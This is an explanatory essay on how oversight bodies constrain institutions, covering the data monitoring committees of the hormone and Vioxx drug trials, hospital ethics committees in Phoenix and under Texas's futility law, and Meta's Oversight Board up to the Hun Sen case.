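A review board judges a study mainly from its plan. Once patients are taking a drug, any evidence of harm builds up in the trial's data, which the researchers and the sponsor (the company or agency paying for the trial) usually agree not to look at. A data monitoring committee reviews the data for them. In 2002 a committee's advice ended a trial of hormone pills in more than 16,000 American women. In late 1999 a different committee saw more heart problems in patients taking the painkiller Vioxx than in those taking an older drug, and let the trial continue.

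### Why outsiders see the results first

In most large drug trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which drug. If doctors learned halfway through that one drug was doing better, they might steer patients towards it or judge symptoms differently. A sponsor that knew the early results could redesign the trial to suit them.

David DeMets, a statistician with 30 years' experience of these committees, says in NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that they consist of physicians, statisticians and sometimes ethicists. They can recommend changing a trial as well as stopping it. The sponsor or the trial's senior researchers choose the members, and each side must accept the other's choice. DeMets thinks the committees do their job well, but he is not a neutral source.

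American rules do not require a committee for every trial. Merck, the maker of Vioxx, had none for a trial of the drug in older people with memory problems. By Merck's count, 29 of 1,067 patients on Vioxx died, compared with 17 of 1,075 on a placebo.

### Why repeated looks need a stricter threshold

Researchers often treat a difference between two groups as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 trials of a drug that does nothing, about 50 would show such a difference by luck if researchers checked the results only once, at the end.

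Now suppose that a committee looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops the trial at the first difference that passes the 5 per cent test. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent, so the committee would wrongly stop about 140 of the 1,000 trials. If each look used only new data, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. It is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

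A stopping boundary is a set of stricter thresholds, fixed in advance, that holds the total chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. With five looks at the data, a threshold of about 1.6 per cent at each look would achieve this. Many trials instead use a boundary devised by the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, which is very strict at first, when the results rest on few patients, and relaxes later. At the first of five looks, the difference must be so large that chance would produce it in only about one in 200,000 trials. At the second, the figure is one in 800. By the last look the threshold is about 4 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that a trial with a single look would use.

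A committee may stop a trial before the results cross the boundary, or continue it afterwards. But stopping without a rule can leave a trial without usable results. In December 2004, amid alarm about similar drugs, researchers ended a study of whether two painkillers could prevent Alzheimer's disease. The data collected by then were too sparse to interpret reliably. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) criticises the researchers who ended the study.

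### The hormone trial

The Women's Health Initiative was a group of studies paid for by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Between 1993 and 1998, one of its trials randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a placebo or two hormones, oestrogen and progestin. Many doctors believed that hormones protected women from heart disease after the menopause, and the trial was supposed to test this over about eight and a half years.

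Its designers also decided in advance which outcomes to watch. According to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, the main measure of benefit was coronary heart disease and the main measure of harm was breast cancer. The boundary for breast cancer was easier to cross than the boundaries for other harms. The committee also had a global index, which counted the first time a woman had any of several serious events: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, a hip fracture, one of three cancers, or death from another cause. Without such an index, the committee would have had to decide under pressure how to weigh hip fractures against breast cancers.

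By late 1999 the committee had seen small increases in heart attacks, strokes and clots, but none had crossed a boundary. In 2000 and again in 2001, the committee recommended telling the women that the hormones now looked unlikely to protect their hearts, according to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, a paper about an Estonian hormone trial. The committee also advised continuing the WHI trial, because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

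At the committee's tenth review of the data, on 31 May 2002, the breast cancer result was 3.19, which crossed the boundary of 2.32. The result is measured as the difference between the groups divided by the variation that chance would normally produce. The global index also pointed towards harm. The committee recommended stopping, and on 9 July the NIH announced that it had stopped the trial. The women had been in the trial for an average of 5.2 years at the time of the review, and 5.6 years when they stopped taking the pills.

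The hazard ratios in the table compare the rate of each event in the two groups. A ratio of 1.26 means the event was 26 per cent more common among women taking hormones.

| Event | Hazard ratio | Cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones | Cases a year per 10,000 women on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 37 | 30 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 | 38 | 30 |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 29 | 21 |
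| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 | 16 | 8 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 10 | 15 |
| Any event in the global index | 1.15 | 170 | 151 |

The 19 extra events a year per 10,000 women amount to about one extra event per 100 women over 5.2 years. Deaths were almost equal in the two groups. The risk to any one woman was small, but millions were taking the pills to prevent disease.

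### The dispute over what the results meant

American prescriptions for menopausal hormones fell from about 90 million a year to under 60 million in 2003, and the FDA required prominent warnings on the packaging. Some researchers thought doctors had overreacted, because the women in the trial were 63 on average and most had started hormones long after the menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, describes the resulting "timing hypothesis" that women who start hormones younger, or sooner after the menopause, may face different risks.

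Critics also attacked the breast cancer finding. The 26 per cent increase was only just distinguishable from chance, and after correction for repeated checks of the data it was not. The committee's test showed a clearer difference because it gave more weight to cancers that appeared later, since hormones were expected to take years to cause them. Later evidence supports the committee. About 20 years after the women joined, the increase was 28 per cent, well beyond what chance would explain.

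In November 2025 the FDA said it would have companies remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from these products. It kept the warning about uterine cancer on oestrogen-only products. Critics complained that the agency had relied on a panel made up largely of supporters of the change. The new labels change the advice to women deciding whether to start treatment, but they are not evidence that the committee was wrong to stop giving this particular pill to healthy women, many of them in their sixties and seventies, in the hope of preventing heart disease.

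The NIH sold no hormones, so it lost a long-planned study but no income by accepting the advice. Wyeth, which made the pills, lost heavily but could not refuse. Public funders have sometimes been readier to stop trials than the committees advising them. Britain's Medical Research Council closed a similar trial in October 2002, although its data monitoring committee had supported continuing, according to *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that the NIH itself ended the companion American trial of oestrogen alone in 2004 because strokes had increased and the heart had not benefited.

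### What the Vioxx committee saw

Merck had much more at stake in VIGOR, the trial it began in January 1999 to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. According to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), researchers gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx, at twice the highest dose then approved for long-term use, or the older painkiller naproxen. The plan included one early look at stomach problems, with a rule for stopping the trial.

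The plan had no equivalent rule for heart problems, although Merck knew before the trial began that a drug of this type might, in theory, promote blood clots. The designers of the hormone trial had set a limit for the harm they feared most, but the VIGOR committee had to decide how many heart problems were too many after it had seen them.

In November 1999 the committee learned that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 of about 4,000 on naproxen. If the drugs were equally safe, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 times. The evidence was a little weaker than that suggests, because a committee that watches many outcomes will sometimes see a striking difference in one of them by luck. The trend worried members, but they noted that the numbers were small and agreed to meet again. In December the risk was still about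 twice as high on Vioxx, and they let the trial run to its planned end in March 2000.

They explained in a written statement to NPR that they could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both. They had some reason to be unsure, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, and Merck's earlier trials had not found more heart problems with Vioxx than with a placebo or other painkillers. But the final count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, so naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Even in the trials most favourable to aspirin, it prevented fewer than half. Curt Furberg, a trials expert at Wake Forest University, told NPR there was no evidence that naproxen protected the heart at all.

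The committee's uncertainty also mattered less to the patients than to Merck, because whatever the cause, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than they would have had on naproxen. Shari Targum, an FDA consultant, concluded that for the heart "naproxen would be the preferred drug" (quoted in Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*).

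Vioxx had a benefit to weigh against this, since 56 patients on it had serious stomach problems, compared with 121 on naproxen. VIGOR had no global index for comparing the harm with the benefit. The nearest equivalent is the share of patients who had any serious medical event, which the FDA's reviewers later put at 9.3 per cent on Vioxx and 7.8 per cent on naproxen. The committee could also have warned the patients while continuing the trial, as the hormone committee did twice, but as far as is known it did not.

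### The missing heart attacks and the chair's contract

The committee did ask Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's investigation at length, reports that Merck wanted to wait. When the committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed counting only the problems reported up to a month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. But Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, says in Pharm Exec's *thought leader scientific expression* that the committee set the cutoff date.

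The cut-off, whoever chose it, left three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx out of the article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article gave the heart attack risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, as 0.2, but gave the stomach results for Vioxx relative to naproxen. Berman argues that this reversal hid a nearly fivefold difference in heart attack risk. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern" about the missing cases.

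Although the committee did not stop the trial, its request changed how Merck analysed the results. According to Merck's document for the FDA, the company had planned to combine the heart results of several trials, and analysed VIGOR separately because the committee asked. The difference might have been much harder to see in a combined analysis.

Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after he accepted the cut-off, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, while some patients were still taking the drugs. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck during that period, then found that he had given paid talks in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private discussions, and wrote the minutes.

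Weinblatt replied that he had used his independent medical judgement and that the committee had finished its work when he took the contract. Merck's lawyer said that the employee's presence had not inhibited anyone. Nothing in the record shows that money changed a vote, and an unpaid committee might have found the evidence just as hard to interpret. But the chair's holding and the employee's presence were avoidable, and because of them we cannot know how five people with no ties to Merck, talking alone, would have decided.

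Stopping in December would have spared the patients about three months on Vioxx. The larger harm came after the committee had finished its work. Merck sold the drug for another four and a half years, and its label did not warn about VIGOR's heart results until April 2002.

Because the committee never recommended stopping VIGOR, Merck never had to decide whether to refuse. It faced that choice in September 2004, in a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Because this trial used a placebo, nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen. The monitoring committee recommended stopping and told John Baron, a researcher who helped to lead the trial. He told Merck, and within a week the company had withdrawn Vioxx worldwide, as Dartmouth's medical magazine reported.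 Merck lost little by ending the trial, which had only about two months left to run. The committee had no power to demand the withdrawal, which ended sales of more than $2.5 billion a year.

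## Hospital ethics committees: Phoenix and Texas

A hospital ethics committee usually considers one patient, whereas the Vioxx committee weighed the risks to thousands. Often the patient's doctors and relatives disagree about treatment. Most hospital ethics committees only give advice, but in 1999 Texas allowed hospitals to end life support against a family's wishes if a committee agreed with the doctor. *Medical futility in Texas* describes the state's combination of a time limit, a compulsory committee review and probable legal immunity as unique.

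### Who sits on the committees, and how many cases they see

In the early 1960s a Seattle committee of mostly laypeople chose which kidney patients would receive scarce dialysis treatment. Faihs, in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, traces modern ethics advice to the 1970s, when organ transplants, intensive care and life support raised new questions for American hospitals. In 1983 only 1 per cent of the country's hospitals had an ethics committee, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016). Since 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has required them to have some way of dealing with ethical questions.

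The best evidence on what these bodies do comes from two national surveys led by Ellen Fox, a physician. The first covered 1999 and 2000 and was published in 2007. For the second, reported in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2022), Fox, Danis and colleagues approached a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018, and 462 took part. They estimated that 86 per cent of hospitals had an ethics consultation service, up from 81 per cent in the first survey.

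The median service had handled three cases in the past year, the same as in the first survey, and 14 per cent had handled none. Activity is concentrated in big hospitals, with a median of 32 cases at those with 500 or more beds and one at those with fewer than 100. The national total almost doubled between the surveys, to about 68,000 cases a year, and the largest hospitals accounted for nearly all of the increase.

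Only 8 per cent of the people who do this work have completed a fellowship or degree in bioethics. Almost half are doctors or nurses, and most of the others are social workers, chaplains, administrators and other health workers. About 4 per cent are lay people. Most members therefore work for the hospital or depend on it for the right to treat patients there, so few ethics committees are as independent as a drug trial's monitors are supposed to be.

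The full committee seldom meets about a patient. A small team usually handles the case at 65 per cent of hospitals, and one person does at another 19 per cent. Ethics consultation services recommend a single course of action in 46 per cent of cases, and in most of the rest they describe a range of acceptable options. Anyone involved in a case can ask for advice. Only a quarter of services must tell the patient or family about a consultation, while more than half must tell the doctor in charge.

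Only 19 per cent of hospitals formally evaluate their ethics consultation service, down from 28 per cent in the first survey. Fox (2016), in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*, had already described concerns that these services operate with little oversight and that poor advice could harm patients. The surveys measure how busy the services are, but not how often doctors changed course because of them.

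### Phoenix: the committee, the doctors and the bishop

In November 2009 a woman in her twenties, 11 weeks pregnant, entered St Joseph's Hospital in Phoenix with life-threatening pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). According to St. Joseph's Hospital and Medical Center's *Bishop Olmsted Announcement* (2011), her chart recorded that her risk of dying was close to 100 per cent if she continued the pregnancy. Her doctors called in the hospital's ethics team, which spoke to several doctors and nurses and read her records. The patient, her family, the doctors and the ethics team agreed to end the pregnancy, and the woman survived.

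St Joseph's was a Catholic hospital and followed directives from the US bishops. These forbid abortion but allow treatment for a serious illness in a pregnant woman, even if the fetus will die as a result. The hospital argued that it had aimed to save the mother, not to end the pregnancy. Thomas Olmsted, the bishop of Phoenix, considered the procedure a direct abortion, which the directives never permit.

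Sister Margaret McBride, a nun and hospital executive, had served on the ethics committee in the case. She told the bishop she believed the procedure was "a morally good and allowable act", the Catholic News Agency (2010) reported. In May 2010 the diocese announced that she had automatically excommunicated herself by agreeing to the procedure. She resigned as vice president of mission services at the bishop's request, but the hospital kept her on its executive team in another post.

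After months of talks, the bishop withdrew the hospital's Catholic status in December 2010. St Joseph's stopped celebrating Mass and removed the Blessed Sacrament from its chapel, but kept its name, policies and procedures. In a published answer, the hospital said it would do the same thing again.

The ethics team approved what the doctors proposed and the patient accepted, so it restrained nobody at the hospital. Its approval may still have mattered, because the hospital's religious authority was likely to condemn the act and the doctors could now point to a decision that colleagues had shared. But nobody has shown that the doctors would have held back without that approval, so the case is weak evidence that the team influenced the outcome.

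The bishop was the one who tried to constrain the hospital. He worked for neither its management nor its parent company, Catholic Healthcare West, but he learned of the case only after the procedure. He withdrew the hospital's Catholic status, and the hospital accepted the loss and stood by its decision. McBride suffered much of the personal harm. The bishop had no authority over a nearby non-Catholic hospital that Catholic Healthcare West also owned.

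### How the Texas procedure works

Disputes in Texas are usually the reverse of the one in Phoenix. The doctors want to stop life support because they think it only prolongs dying or suffering, while a relative who speaks for the unconscious patient wants it to continue. People call these "medical futility" disputes, although doctors and ethicists have never agreed on a definition of futile treatment.

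Pope, in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*, describes the procedure that the Texas Advance Directives Act set up in 1999:

1. The doctor in charge refuses to continue the treatment and refers the case to the hospital's ethics or medical committee.
2. The hospital gives the family at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, with a statement of their rights and a list of organisations that may help with a transfer.
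3. The committee meets. The family may attend, and the doctor in charge may not be a member.
4. The committee gives the family a written explanation of its decision.
5. If it agrees with the doctor, the hospital must continue life support for ten days and make a reasonable effort to find another hospital or doctor willing to provide it.
6. If nobody accepts the patient by then, the hospital may withdraw life support.

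A family can ask a judge for more time, but the judge may grant it only if a transfer is reasonably likely. Most lawyers think the judge may not consider whether the committee was right. Doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure are immune from civil lawsuits, criminal charges and professional discipline. Hospitals may also refuse treatment without following it, but their legal protection is then less certain.

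The search for another hospital is supposed to test the committee's judgement, because if nobody else will treat the patient, the committee was probably right. But few hospitals want a patient whom another hospital's committee has already turned down. In two well-known cases involving babies, the hospitals approached 40 and 30 others, and all refused. In 2016 the state's official list of organisations willing to help included only three health-care providers.

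### How often committees side with doctors

Texas did not require hospitals to report their cases until 2023, so the evidence comes from surveys and individual hospitals. Pope found that committees in published studies agreed with the doctor in more than 70 per cent of cases. At Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital, the committee agreed with the doctor in 30 of 34 cases between 2000 and 2013.

Committees therefore disagreed with the doctor in between an eighth and nearly a third of cases, while the Israeli directors disagreed with one proposal in 40. The comparison favors the committees, because they see only disputed cases, while most board business is routine. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that hospital committees approve everything.

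Robert Fine, a doctor at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas, and Thomas Mayo, a law professor, helped write the law and described its early use in *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003). Baylor had 14 futility disputes in the year before the law took effect and 36 in the 16 months afterwards. In 29 of the 36, the family promptly agreed to stop treatment. Five went through the formal procedure, and the committee seems to have backed the doctors each time. Three of these families then agreed, and in the other two cases the patient died during the waiting period.

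Martin Smith and colleagues surveyed 200 Texas hospitals in a study published in 2007. The table compares their results, as Pope reports them, with Memorial Hermann's.

| Outcome | 200 hospitals, 1999–2004 (256 cases) | Memorial Hermann, 2000–2013 (30 cases in which the committee backed the doctor) |
|---|---|---|
| Family agreed to stop treatment | 71 | 3 |
| Another facility took the patient | 30 | 4 |
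| Patient died during the process or waiting period | 78 | 7 |
| Patient improved and doctors reconsidered | 8 | not reported |
| Hospital withdrew treatment after the wait | 33 | 15 |
| Hospital continued treatment after the wait | 45 | not reported |

The survey's outcomes add up to 265, so it must have counted some patients twice or contain an error, and Memorial Hermann's outcomes leave one patient unaccounted for. The last two rows still show that hospitals often kept treating patients after a committee had permitted them to stop. When the waiting period ended, the surveyed hospitals had 78 living patients whose treatment they could legally stop, and they continued treating 45 of them.

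Hospitals also settle most disputes without the procedure. Sixteen large hospitals reported 974 futility disputes over periods of two to five years. They used the procedure in 65 and withdrew treatment in 27. But the law may also affect disputes settled without it, because a family that expects to lose may give up early. The committee's existence may therefore strengthen the hospital's position, whereas a company board may restrain managers who expect it to refuse them.

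### Tinslee Lewis

Tinslee Lewis was born prematurely in February 2019 with a rare heart defect and spent her first years at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. By that autumn she depended on a ventilator and heavy sedation. Her doctors thought she would never improve and that treatment was causing her pain. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Judge rules baby at Cook Children's can be taken off life support*, the hospital's ethics committee voted unanimously on 30 October to end treatment, and the next day it gave her mother, Trinity Lewis, ten days' notice.

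On 10 November, the last day, a judge ordered the hospital to wait. Another judge replaced him after the hospital complained of bias, and in January 2020 she ruled that the hospital could withdraw life support. The hospital said it had approached at least 19 other facilities and that all agreed with its diagnosis. It also said the child nearly died several times a day and needed painful emergency treatment each time. The governor and the attorney general of Texas sided with the family.

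In July 2020 a state appeals court reversed the ruling and kept her on life support. The supreme courts of Texas and the United States declined to hear the hospital's appeals. BioEdge's *Is it futile to defend the Texas 'futile care' law?* reported that she went home in April 2022, aged three. An opponent of the law wrote in Humanize (2022) that the hospital became more cooperative as the trial approached because it risked losing both the case and the law.

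The committee had acted within the law, and a court stopped the hospital from carrying out the committee's decision. Tinslee's return home shows that the doctors were wrong to think she could not recover enough to leave the hospital, but not that they were wrong about her pain, their other argument. Trinity Lewis said that her daughter was not suffering and enjoyed things as other children do. No medical test could settle whether the months of treatment were worth the burden on the child, so it matters who sits on the committee.

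### What Texas changed in 2023

The case helped bring opponents and defenders of the law together to negotiate. According to the Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'*, doctors and hospitals spent months before the 2023 legislative session working out changes to it with Catholic bishops, disability groups and two anti-abortion organisations, including Texas Right to Life, which had backed the Lewis family in court.

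The Texas Legislature increased the notice before a committee meeting from 48 hours to seven days, and the wait after its decision from ten days to 25. Relatives may now speak at the meeting and bring a lawyer, a doctor or other supporters. The committee must name its members, explain its reasons and list the hospitals that refused a transfer. It may not judge the patient's quality of life, but it may consider whether treatment would prolong dying or cause severe pain that the benefits do not outweigh. The hospital must usually perform surgery to insert a breathing or feeding tube if that would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient.

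The amendment gave families more time and information, but it did not require any committee member to come from outside the hospital. Judges still cannot reconsider whether the treatment is appropriate.

Hospitals must now report each case to the state within 180 days of notifying the family. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) counted no reports between September 2023, when the law took effect, and the end of that year, but this proves little because hospitals had 180 days to report. Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) found that later reports also show almost no hospitals using the procedure. It offers four explanations: hospitals settle disputes by talking, families give in, doctors give in, or hospitals fail to report.

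The state's data could help show whether patients without insurance are more likely to lose treatment. However, the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* requires the state to withhold the breakdown by insurance, race, age and sex if hospitals file fewer than ten reports in a year. The state must then wait for a year with at least ten reports to release it.

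### Do the committees protect patients or hospitals?

George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, described ethics committees in the title of a 1991 essay as moving "from ethical comfort to ethical cover". He worried that a committee concerned with legal risk would give a hospital a respectable reason for what it already wanted to do. The Texas law makes this worry more serious, because it gives a hospital immunity for following the committee's procedure even if the committee was wrong.

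Pope objects that the people who judge disputes over stopping treatment without consent work for one side, the hospital. He takes no position on whether hospitals should stop treatment this way. Smith's survey found that most of the special committees Texas hospitals had set up for these cases were made up entirely of doctors and administrators, and hardly any had community members. At Memorial Hermann, senior managers appointed three doctors and three nurses to sit with a physician chair.

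Money makes this conflict worse. Life support is expensive, and at one large Houston hospital at least seven of the patients whose treatment ended had no insurance. In another Houston case, a woman suffered brain damage after her breathing tube came out in hospital, and the hospital began the procedure within days. Her representatives argued in court that the committee had a conflict of interest because she had exhausted her public insurance and the hospital might face a claim over her care. No court tested these allegations.

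The law's defenders point out that before it, doctors who feared lawsuits often gave in and continued treatment that they considered cruel. Courts were slow, and many patients died before a judge could rule. Fine and Mayo said in Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* that the law was meant to replace such confrontations with a cooperative process. Some families are relieved when the committee makes the decision for them. The committee also acts as a check on the doctor, who would otherwise decide alone.

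Both sides can accept that committees agree with doctors in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, because the committees may be biased or the doctors may bring them only the clearest cases. Giving the same files to an internal committee and an outside one, much as GAO sent one proposal to three review boards, would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the critics' best evidence is the way hospitals choose committee members. Committees do sometimes refuse to side with the doctors, which is the best evidence against the harshest version of the critics' claim.

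Pope proposes adding outside members and letting judges check whether the committee followed a fair procedure and had substantial evidence, without deciding the medical question again. American law already gives doctors this kind of protection when a hospital disciplines them.

### What committees did in sudden emergencies

The Texas procedure now takes more than a month, so it is useless when a doctor has hours to decide. Under the 1999 law, a hospital in such cases does not have to give one patient treatment that it could provide only by denying the same treatment to another.

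After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, floodwater surrounded Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans and its generators failed. Rescue workers later recovered 45 bodies. The journalist Sheri Fink reported that a group of doctors had decided patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should leave last, and that staff injected at least 17 patients with morphine or a sedative during the evacuation. Police arrested a surgeon, Anna Pou, and two nurses in 2006. Pou said she had meant to relieve suffering, and in 2007 a grand jury declined to indict her. As far as is known, the hospital's ethics committee took no part in deciding the evacuation order or the injections. The committee had no way to meet as usual, and no rule required the doctors to consult anyone.

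Hospitals had more warning when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. Ethicists and committee members helped write policies for choosing who would get a ventilator if there were too few. Many policies gave the choice to a triage officer or team who was not treating the patients, so that the patients' own doctors would not have to make it. But when Armand Antommaria and colleagues surveyed hospitals linked to American bioethics programmes that spring, 36 of 67 had no policy yet. Most hospitals then avoided the choice by adding intensive care beds and moving patients. But in September 2021, Idaho allowed all its hospitals to ration care.

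The ethics committees therefore contributed mainly by writing rules in advance, and there is little evidence of how well those rules would have worked. Overseers outside the hospitals changed some of the rules. In April 2020, after disability groups complained, federal civil rights officials persuaded Alabama to abandon a plan that could have denied ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities.

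Texas doctors face a choice much like the one in Phoenix when a patient needs an emergency abortion, but the penalty is harsher. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, a Texas doctor who performs an illegal abortion can face life in prison. The ban has an exception for medical emergencies, but it depends on the doctor's reasonable medical judgement. A committee can support that judgement, but its approval does not give the doctor the immunity that Texas gives to doctors who withdraw life support.

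In the 1950s and 1960s, many American hospitals required a panel of doctors to approve each abortion. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that made this approval compulsory. Today no public register records what ethics committees advise in these cases, so nobody can count how often they have helped a doctor act or added to the delay.

The delays themselves are well documented. In August 2022 Mylissa Farmer's waters broke about 18 weeks into her pregnancy, far too early for the baby to survive. Hospitals in Missouri and Kansas declined to end the pregnancy even though she risked a serious infection, so she travelled to Illinois for an abortion. Federal investigators later found that both hospitals had broken the law on emergency care. In 2025 Texas amended its ban to clarify that doctors need not wait until the danger to the woman is imminent.

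## Meta's Oversight Board from the Trump suspension to 2026

Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings and recommendations, and Meta has to respond to them publicly, whereas outsiders can rarely find out what a hospital ethics committee advised. By the board's account, Meta has complied with every ruling on an individual post. But it has declined advice that would have been more burdensome to follow, and in January 2025 it rewrote its rules on speech without consulting the board.

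### How the board works and who pays for it

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, announced the board in 2018, when the company was facing criticism over the spread of hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar and the leak of users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. At the end of 2025 it had 21 members, who serve fixed terms and include academics, journalists and a former Danish prime minister.

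Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that Meta committed $130 million to the board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The money is in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more.

Most cases begin with a user who thinks Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave one up. Users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals process, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Meta can also refer cases itself. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, the board received 558,235 cases that year, eight of them from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases. In 31 of the 65, Meta reversed itself after the board asked about the post, and the board published only a short summary.

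A board ruling requires Meta to restore, remove or leave up the post in question, unless doing so could break the law. This obligation comes from the board's charter, which Meta wrote, not from a statute. The board usually adds recommendations about Meta's rules and how it enforces them. Meta may decline these but must reply publicly within 60 days. Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion, which is nonbinding advice on a general question.

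### Trump's suspension

On 6 January 2021 a mob attacked the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes from the presidential election. Facebook removed two posts in which Donald Trump, then president, told the rioters to go home but also praised them. It blocked him from posting for 24 hours, and the next day it extended the block indefinitely. Two weeks later, after Trump had left office, it asked the board whether the block was right and how it should treat political leaders in general.

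The board answered on 5 May in *Former President Trump’s suspension*. It agreed that Trump had broken the rule against praising violence and that Facebook had been right to suspend him, given the danger at the time and his 35 million followers. But Facebook's published rules did not allow for indefinite suspension. Facebook normally removed a post, suspended an account for a fixed time or disabled the account for good. The board called this penalty "indeterminate and standardless" and gave Facebook six months to choose one that followed its own rules.

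Facebook had wanted the board to settle the matter, but the members replied that the company was trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then asking someone else to resolve it. *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes the board as having "punted" and dates its slow disappearance from public view to that decision. Clegg (2021), in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, welcomed the ruling on Facebook's behalf and noted that the board had not said how long the suspension should last.

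Facebook responded in June 2021, one month into the six the Board had allowed. It set the suspension at two years from 7 January and published a scale of penalties for public figures who incite violence during unrest. In January 2023 Meta judged that the risk had receded enough and announced that Trump could return. Two years later it agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit he had brought over the suspension.

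The board made Facebook replace an open-ended penalty with a fixed one and write down the rule. It had less influence on the question that mattered most to the public, which was whether Trump could use the platform. Facebook had suspended him before the board saw the case, and Facebook alone decided when he could come back. An order to restore his accounts in May 2021 would have been a much harder test of the company's promise to obey the board.

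### What Facebook left out about its most prominent users

Facebook declined to answer seven of the 46 questions the board asked in the Trump case, including some about how its design choices had spread his posts. It told the board about a system called cross-check. When reviewers or software flagged a post from certain "high profile" accounts, Facebook reviewed it again internally before acting. Facebook said this was meant to reduce mistakes and that it had never had a general rule that was more permissive toward politicians.

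In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check covered millions of users and that Facebook let some of them break its rules. The board reviewed what the company had told it and concluded in October that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook had asked for advice on how to treat political leaders, but had mentioned cross-check only in reply to a direct question. It had also told the board that the system affected only a "small number" of decisions, and later admitted that this could be misleading.

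Facebook then asked for an advisory opinion on cross-check, which the board published in December 2022 with 32 recommendations. According to the board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025), posts that broke the rules had stayed up for days, and sometimes weeks or months, while they waited for the extra review. Posts get most of their views soon after they appear, so even a short delay could defeat the purpose of removing them. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance" that had let some users escape penalties.

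Meta agreed to act on 26 of the 32 recommendations, in full or in part. It changed how it chose and audited the accounts on the list, and it worked through the backlog. Meta told the board that the time to resolve 90 per cent of the reviews created in the first half of 2023 was 96 per cent shorter than in the previous six months.

This is probably the board's most substantial effect on how Meta runs its platforms. But the board could investigate only because an employee had leaked documents. It had already come across cross-check in the Trump case and recommended that Facebook explain it, but had not learned how large the system was.

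### A withdrawn question and a refused suspension

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Meta temporarily let users in the region call for violence against the invading soldiers. It asked the board for an opinion on its rules for the war, then withdrew the request in May, citing safety and security. The board said it was disappointed. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* accepts that Meta had few good options, since Russia had threatened the employees of technology companies. But the threats had begun by September 2021, months before Meta asked for the opinion. By withdrawing the request, Meta took back an important decision once the stakes were high enough, as critics had always expected.

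In a speech he streamed on Facebook in January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened to have his political opponents beaten. Meta judged that the video broke its rules but left it up because it was newsworthy. On 29 June, less than four weeks before a national election, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended that it suspend Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months.

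Hun Sen moved to the messaging service Telegram and talked of blocking Facebook in Cambodia. His government barred the board's members from the country and told Meta's representative to leave. Meta removed the video, as it was required to, but at the end of August, after the election, it refused to suspend him. It said a suspension would not fit its policies, including the scale of penalties for public figures that it had written after the Trump ruling.

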